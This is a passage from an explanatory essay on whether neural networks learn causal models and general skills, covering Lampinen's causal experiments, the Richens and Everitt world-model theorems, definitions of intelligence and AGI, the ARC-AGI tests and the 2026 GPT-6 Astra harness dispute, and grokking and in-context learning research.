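Lampinen and colleagues tested this with small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, linked by randomly chosen causes and effects. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions. In the training worlds, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test worlds, D had the strongest influence on E, and the transformer had to discover this by experimenting.

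The transformer came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each world, it also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including combinations that had not appeared in training.

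The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the transformer could intervene during the test. In a follow-up, the researchers found that the transformer had to experiment in the new world and could not rely on watching alone. Training on passive data had given it a method for finding causes. People had written the expert program that used this method, so the experiment does not show that a network would invent it. The worlds were also tiny, had no feedback loops, and offered few possible actions.

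The researchers then gave a text puzzle to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model could make an object unique in one feature, pick it up and see whether it earned the reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the correct feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still solve the puzzle when the third feature was correct, and this held whichever feature was left out of the examples. But it succeeded only if the examples included explanations and written reasoning. The researchers had also chosen examples that worked well on the other two features.

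Explanations also helped when rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture. Some networks also had to predict an explanation that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the features, these networks chose the object with the unique shape. Pearl had written that a system that only optimises some property of its data makes no reference to the world outside that data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide such a reference, though in their experiment the explanations already identified shape as the relevant feature.

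### The objection that language models recite

Critics think that this kind of borrowing is all that language models do. Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots" in 2023. Willig and colleagues (quoted by Lampinen and colleagues) argue that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", so we should not expect them to generalise to new causal questions. On this view, a model produces the sentence "smoking causes cancer" because it has fitted a pattern found in many texts.

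The objection is a good reason to distrust tests that use familiar facts. A model that has read about smoking and cancer can recall the right answer without reasoning about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that language models had achieved the best results so far on some causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning.

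The puzzle with three features counts against the strongest form of the objection, because the model could not have read which feature was correct in a new puzzle and had to use the results of its own experiments. Still, colour and shape are very familiar, and the worked examples demonstrated the procedure. A harder test would use invented variables with unfamiliar mechanisms and leave the model to plan its own experiments. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so its dependence on explanations is weak evidence about the limits of current models.

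In 2018 Pearl told Quanta Magazine that he expected people to first program models of reality into machines, perhaps within ten years, and machines to later propose and refine models of their own. Lampinen and colleagues gave their transformer no such hand-built model, but they did give it recordings of an expert that knew how to experiment.

### What robust and general agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt asked whether an agent needs causal knowledge, rather than whether training produces it. They considered an agent that makes good decisions even after someone changes how its environment works, and measured its performance by regret, the gap between its average score and the best possible one. They proved that if regret stays small across a sufficiently wide range of changes, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment,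 which becomes more accurate as regret decreases.

The coin worlds show roughly how the proof works. Suppose an agent must guess Y without seeing X. An experimenter forces X to 1 with probability q and to 0 otherwise, and the agent knows q. In model A, Y is 1 with probability q, so a good agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when q passes one half. In model B, q has no effect on Y, so a good agent always guesses 1 if the hidden coin comes up 1 even slightly more often than 0. An observer can therefore distinguish the two worlds by finding the value of q, if any, at which the agent's guess switches.

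The proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable that affects its score, including ones it can't see, though it is allowed to know what the change is. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The proof also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as classifying an image, although Richens and Everitt expected it could be extended. An agent that handles fewer kinds of change may need only part of the causal model.

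Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here a world model is a set of probabilities for what follows each action in each situation. For any goal made up of at most n steps, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer can then recover each probability p in the world model with an error of at most

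√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To recover the agent's model of its environment, the observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals and notes which one it pursues. If p is one half and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. In a test with 20 situations and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

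This theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules never change, and that the agent can see its whole state and get from any state to any other. It does not apply to agents that care only about the very next step, which provably need no world model. A general agent also does not need to know everything about causes. If two variables always change at the same moment, it can pursue its goals perfectly without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

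Both theorems weaken the contrast between functions and models. A function that works well in enough different situations must contain a model, at least in the sense that someone could extract one from its behaviour. But this does not mean the agent uses the model when it plans.

Optimists can take the theorems as a reason to expect that training on many tasks will lead networks to learn how the world works. Richens and colleagues think this may explain abilities that appear without specific training. But they also conclude that producing a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Neither theorem guarantees that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. However long engineers train a network on observations of the two coins, it cannot learn whether X affects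 Y unless it can force X itself or receives information from someone who has.

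## What general learning means and how it is tested

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. People who argue about AGI usually expect a general system to also learn to cope with environments nobody prepared it for. They measure this ability in different ways, which is one reason some of them announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived while others looked at the same results and disagreed.

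### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Engineers and chess experts had put in most of its knowledge by hand, so its victory was better evidence of their ability to learn than of its own. It could not have learned draughts, which many children pick up in an afternoon.

François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training examples. On his definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's score is the average over those tasks of

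skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had before starting the task. Experience is the amount of useful new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave out, so a test that only repeats those examples adds nothing to the system's score. If two systems reach the same skill at the same game, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and experience, it scores a tenth as high. The full formula also averages over different courses of training and weights some tasks more than others. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job. No procedure can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula serves mainly as a guide for designing tests.

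General learning is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently across a wide range of tasks without special preparation for them. Chollet's formula is one attempt to define that ability precisely.

### A measure over all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different measure in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

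Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter called universal intelligence.

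An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns the full reward in that 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere therefore scores about one millionth. An agent that earns half the reward in the 10-bit environment scores 512 times as much. To score well, an agent has to do reasonably well in many simple environments.

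Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The value of K also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language matters much more for short programs, which dominate the sum, than for very long ones. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can give almost any simple agent a nearly ideal score.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for prior knowledge, so an agent with the right responses built in scores as well as one that discovers them. Chollet objects to this. However, no agent could have responses for infinitely many environments built in, so a high scorer would have to learn. But the formula also sums over countless environments unlike the world people live in, and Chollet prefers to compare machines with humans on tasks that humans can do.

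### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms in 1996. According to the theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible function, with each function counted equally. Sceptics sometimes cite it to argue that general learning is mathematically impossible.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the right answer to each is either 0 or 1. There are then 16 possible functions. A learner sees the answers for three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two of the 16 functions match them, and those two give different answers for the fourth input. If all 16 functions are equally likely, any learner will be right half the time on average, the same as guessing at random.

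So no system can be better than chance at learning everything, and a claim that a machine can "learn anything" has to mean something narrower. The theorem does not rule out a machine that learns whatever people can learn. People are subject to it too, and they can learn because the world is not a random draw from all possible functions. When inputs are long, nearly all functions are useless, patternless lists of answers. Legg and Hutter explicitly drop the theorem's assumption by giving simpler environments more weight. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data sets are far simpler than typical random ones and that neural networks also favour simplicity.

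### Five definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is useful for anyone worried about jobs, but it concerns skill rather than the ability to learn. A company could meet it by preparing a system for one occupation after another, even if the system never learned anything without that preparation.

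Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He includes the ability to invent, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only early twentieth-century physics could arrive at general relativity. A system that lacks even one human cognitive ability does not meet this definition, however much useful work it does.

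In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists use for human intelligence tests and gave each a maximum of 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision and zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a convention, and the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new from one day to the next.

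The definition closest to general learning comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a view of general intelligence that is among the most permissive. In a September 2026 interview with Musser for Scientific American (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*), he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig had already written in 2023 that AGI was here.

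The verdict on one and the same system can therefore go either way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example:

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown: 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests for AI agents |
| Has all human cognitive abilities | No, if it cannot yet invent as scientists do or keep learning after training |
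| Scores 100 on the ten-ability profile | No, if it lacks long-term memory storage as GPT-5 did; it could then reach at most 90 |
| Acquires any skill as efficiently as a human | Yes for one family of puzzle games; unknown for most other skills |
| Handles open-ended tasks through language | Yes, as did the chatbots of 2023 |

The two percentages in the first row are OpenAI's own figures, collected in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The puzzle-game result comes from the test series that Chollet designed to measure general learning.

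### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. A task typically consists of two to six pairs of coloured grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells. Each pair shows a grid before and after a transformation. The test-taker has to work out the rule, which is different for every task, and apply it to a new grid. In one kind of task, several shapes are scattered over the first grid and only the largest remains in the second. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes others in which objects move as if pulled by gravity. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only notions such as object, shape and symmetry that developmental psychologists find in young children.

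Chollet made each task unique so that a system could not memorise the answers, and gave only a handful of examples per task, too few to fit a curve to each one from scratch. For several years the test worked as he intended. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did badly, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they still do if they have to answer without intermediate reasoning. Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, which are LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent in December 2024, and 88 per cent with much more computing power.

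ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, so a program could no longer score well by trying combinations of simple operations. People take about five minutes per task, compared with half a minute in the first version. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent, and a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly had reached 54 per cent, according to ARC Prize. Seven months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 per cent for Anthropic's newer model, and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

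ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the worked examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo, or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player can discover only by trying things. The designers wanted to exclude systems that do well only when they are given the relevant information and told what to do with it.

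The designers also guarded against luck by requiring that a player who presses keys at random pass a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy first level. To avoid repetition, they counted two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. They made the 110 hidden games differ in kind from the 25 public ones because they believed developers had found a way round the earlier tests.

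### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score depends on how many actions a system needs to finish each level of a game it has never seen. If a typical successful human takes h actions and the system takes a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for the level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

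Suppose that the human figure is 10 actions on each of five levels, and that a system finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 0.11

It completed most of the levels and scored 11 per cent. The best score at launch, 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but it does not mean the model could make progress in only one game out of 200.

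*ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but an average person would fall well short of that. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had a stake in the result, but the estimate is consistent with how the designers chose the games.

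The measure also counts only moves, so a system can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* follows Chollet in describing intelligence as the rate at which a system converts information from its surroundings into a working strategy. This rate accounts for the experience a system gains inside the game but not for its prior knowledge or earlier training, which Chollet's own formula includes in the denominator along with experience.

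### What a harness is and why it changed the score

A language model by itself only turns one text into another. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it each new grid, sends its moves to the game and determines which parts of earlier turns stay in its input. A harness may also provide tools, such as one for writing and running programs.

ARC Prize wanted to test every company's models with the same simple harness. Its standard version tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, and keeps the model's visible replies from turn to turn. OpenAI examined the failures of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and blamed the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the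 model's reasoning and replacing old material with a summary. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize answered, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. When Astra appeared on 3 September, it ran the model both ways on the 55 games it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the second arrangement the provider adapter. The results differ according to how much reasoning the testers asked for:

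| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but under the standard harness Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

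The gap matters first for comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score. The best published scores on the standard harness rose from 0.50 per cent in March to 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and then to Astra's 62.7 per cent.

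The choice of harness also affects what the test measures. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and the standard harness tests this. But human testers, unlike a model in that harness, could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. The 99.9 per cent figure is arguably more informative about whether Astra can learn a new game, because the adapter lets it keep what it has learned.

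That defence would not work for every harness. A team at Duke University built one around three public games before ARC Prize tried it on others. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. People had supplied some of the strategy in the Duke harness, whereas Astra's adapter supplies memory and nothing specific to these games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same features with OpenAI's models.

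### Learning on the spot or preparation for the test

The results have two main interpretations. One is that Astra learns how an unfamiliar game works and becomes good at it, which is what general learning means. The other is that its developers prepared it for this kind of test, and its success may not extend far beyond such tests.

There is a good case that Astra learned on the spot. The games were hidden, came without instructions and were nearly impossible to win by chance. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so it must have learned each game's rules in context, from its own moves and their results. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and it acknowledges that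 this was wrong.

Astra's notes also look like those of a system building a model of its surroundings. It invented a terse notation for each game. In a game with extending arms, it recorded their lengths and planned its moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. When researchers let it run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate the maze, fight the guards, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

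*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could prepare a model to beat the older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, without copying a single hidden task. A model invents new tasks in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, a hidden one is likely to resemble something the model has practised. The designers believe that something like this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Their evidence includes a reasoning record in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours, although the testers had given it only grids of numbers and had not mentioned ARC.

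Cognizant's small network shows how well a system that is not a general learner can score through preparation alone. It has 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. Cognizant trained it only on ARC data and designed its architecture for ARC's grids. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, and public tasks are a weaker test than hidden ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with a program that contains no neural network, so well-chosen built-in knowledge is also enough to solve parts of that test.

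The evidence that models were trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted training as a plausible reason for Opus 5's sudden rise, which Anthropic had not explained. Astra's gains on other tests were less consistent than its ARC score would suggest. On a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra got the same score as the model it replaced, although it did much better on some parts, such as avoiding false statements. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, so the two models may have tied partly because the old version no longer separated the best models. ARC Prize tries to discount training aimed at its games, but it cannot inspect the companies' training data.

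Nobody outside the companies can tell from scores alone which interpretation is right, and both may be partly right. Lampinen and colleagues' transformer learned from recordings how to run experiments, then used the method to discover causes it had never seen. Astra may likewise have practised exploring grid games during training and still have had to work out each hidden game. That would be real learning within a familiar kind of task, but it would score lower under Chollet's formula than the same performance without the practice.

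A better test would give a model a kind of task that nobody had published before its training ended. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close, since only a few sample games had been available beforehand. Models that had done well on the earlier ARC-AGI grid puzzles scored below 1 per cent. But the standard harness may have lowered their scores, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result does not fully distinguish an inability to learn from an inability to remember.

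### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet's views have changed as new results have appeared. His textbook describes deep learning models as curves that generalise only to inputs much like their training data. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that they have not practised. It says that they can automate a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. The paper argues that human reasoning depends less on knowledge of a field, and that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce fundamentally new ideas are "still well outside our reach".

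That was in April, before Astra. The September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, accepts that Astra efficiently builds causal models of new environments and reaches goals in them without instructions. It calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most situations people deal with. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

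Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated Chollet's older and harsher charge that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet made it on a podcast in 2024, before o3 took the test, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

Critics may feel that the target keeps moving. When ARC Prize previewed its third test in 2025, its team wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. The gap has now closed on this test, at least with the adapter. That does not mean AGI is here, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it. Passing a test of this sort shows general learning only over the range of tasks in the test, though failing it can show that a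 system lacks general learning. The series could still provide positive evidence if designers tried hard to find new tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines do not, and kept failing. It would then be difficult to say what was missing.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra on 3 September as the start of the AGI era. He told reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "it might be about this model", and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, an association of researchers who used the term long before the companies did, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Both men lead companies that profit from excitement about AI. Astra's scores on tests of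 agents' work make Brockman's view hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter.

Knoop replied for ARC Prize that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system would have to complete eight of them, a standard that hardly any human could meet. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

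Other objections concern how the systems learn. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI known, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. His comparison also sets a high bar, because a machine that could do whatever an experienced researcher can do would satisfy several of the definitions above.

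The most careful case that human-level artificial intelligence already exists appeared as a comment in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the linguist Leon Bergen, and Mikhail Belkin, whose work on double descent appears earlier. They argued that general intelligence requires breadth across many fields and enough depth in each, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking, since no human is perfect or masters everything, and people would not demand that an alien think as they do. They noted that judges in a version of Turing's test had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people, and that newer models had solved olympiad problems and helped with research mathematics.

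Chen and colleagues also responded to the complaint that LLMs learn inefficiently. They argued that the amount of data a system needed to gain an ability does not affect whether it has that ability now, just as an expert who studied for twenty years is no less an expert than one who studied for five. This is a good answer if intelligence is defined by what a system can do. It does not meet Chollet's objection, because he defines intelligence by how a system acquires abilities, and the expert who needed twenty years may well take longer to master the next subject.

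## Whether trained networks hold memorised answers, shortcuts or algorithms

A test score shows how often a network is right, but usually not how it finds its answers. Take a network that answers 158 when asked for 226 − 68. It may have stored this answer during training. It may combine rough rules, such as one that puts the result between 150 and 165 and another that makes it end in 8, which can fail on longer numbers. It may subtract column by column, which works for numbers of any length. Or it may be able to learn an operation that was not in its training data. Given 3 ⊕ 4 = 10 and 5 ⊕ 1 = 11, it would then answer 8 for 2 ⊕ 4, because ⊕ doubles the first number and adds the second.

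Fitting can therefore produce at least four things in a network: stored answers, shortcuts that work on familiar inputs, a general algorithm for one task, and a procedure for learning new tasks. People who dismiss deep learning as curve fitting usually have stored answers and shortcuts in mind, while those who expect it to lead to AGI are counting on procedures for learning new tasks.

Testing a network on new examples similar to its training data can reveal memorised answers, and testing it on unusual inputs often reveals shortcuts. But a large enough collection of shortcuts can look like an algorithm in these tests, so researchers also trace the computations inside networks. This is far easier with small networks, so the clearest results come from models much simpler than any commercial system.

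### A network that memorised first and generalised later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic like that of a clock, where 8 + 7 makes 3 because the count starts again after 12. In one experiment, on division with numbers that start again at 97, the network trained on half of all the possible equations. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of these right but still failed on the other half, so it had apparently just memorised the answers. After close to a million steps, it also solved almost every equation it had never seen. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking. Networks took longer to generalise when they were trained on fewer equations.

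In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round to 0 at 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800. Every training step used all of these sums, and the loss included a penalty on large weights. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 steps, but its answers to new sums became reliable only between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps.

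The method the network had learned amounts to turning the hand of a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour dial is 30 degrees, so to add 8 and 7, the hand turns 240 degrees and then another 210. The total is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which leaves the hand at 3 o'clock. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the network needs no extra step to restart the count.

The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them as in school trigonometry:

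cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 8 and 7, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With one dial, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. On a second dial, where each number moves the hand five hours instead of one, they both score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both dials, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used the same method with 113 positions and five dials.

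To check this, they removed the contribution of the five dials, which ruined the network's answers, even to sums from the training data. Removing everything else did no harm. They also found that generalisation had been less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric method had been developing since the network finished memorising, but the stored answers interfered with it. The method needs smaller weights than a large store of answers, so the penalty on large weights favoured it, and training eventually removed the stored answers.

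Fitting 3,800 examples by gradient descent produced a rule that is right for all 12,769 sums, which refutes the claim that a fitted network can only blend stored examples. The rule is still narrow, since the network cannot represent the number 113.

### How far grokking extends

Late generalisation does not prove that a network has discovered a clever algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, deliberately produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They explain it by the size of the network's weights. A network that starts with large weights memorises the training data quickly, but it generalises only once its weights have shrunk to an intermediate range, which takes a long time. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, the fitting of straight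 lines. To establish that a network has learned an algorithm, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as Nanda and colleagues did.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while developers usually train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered data with very large steps, to produce something like large-scale grokking. He suggests that human brains may learn this way, which would explain why people generalise so well from little data. He proposes tests on arithmetic and small images, but rates the idea "unlikely".

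There is some direct evidence that language models contain the clock method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically on addition. The models represented numbers along a helix, which combines several dials with a straight line for the number's overall size, and used it to add. These models are many thousands of times larger than the toy networks but far smaller than frontier models.

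### Learning new tasks from examples

Researchers can use in-context learning to test whether a network contains a procedure that learns, because the parameters stay fixed and the network can learn only from its input. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on lists of examples. Each list came from a random linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden factor and adds the results. With just two inputs and the factors 3 and 2, a list might contain (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 2, followed by (2, 1), for which the correct answer is 8.

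Every list used new factors, so memorising particular functions helped little. After training, the network did about as well on new functions as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a linear function. Fitting had therefore produced a network that could itself fit functions. The same approach worked when the functions were decision trees or small neural networks.

What a network learns depends heavily on how many different tasks it is trained on. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images in the same random way and shuffled the labels. Transformers trained on a few tasks memorised them. With more tasks, they learned to identify which training task they had been given. With on the order of ten thousand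 tasks, they could learn to classify images in tasks that were not in their training data.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) located the change more precisely. They used linear functions with eight inputs and varied how many different functions the training data contained. With few functions, the network behaved as if it were choosing the best match for the examples from a list of known functions, so it did badly on a new one. Somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 functions, it switched to behaving like ridge regression, a textbook method that works for any linear function.

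It was not obvious that the network would switch, because choosing from the list is always the best possible strategy for the functions in the training data, however long the list. By switching above the threshold, the network gave up a little accuracy on its training tasks and became much better at new ones. Its inductive bias must have favoured the general method over the list.

These were all small transformers, and the researchers chose the kind of task each was trained on. A network that can learn any linear function from examples cannot learn chess in the same way. But the results make it plausible that language models also contain procedures for learning, because their training text involves far more than 33,000 different tasks. The experiments do not show how wide a range of tasks such procedures cover in a frontier model.

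### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

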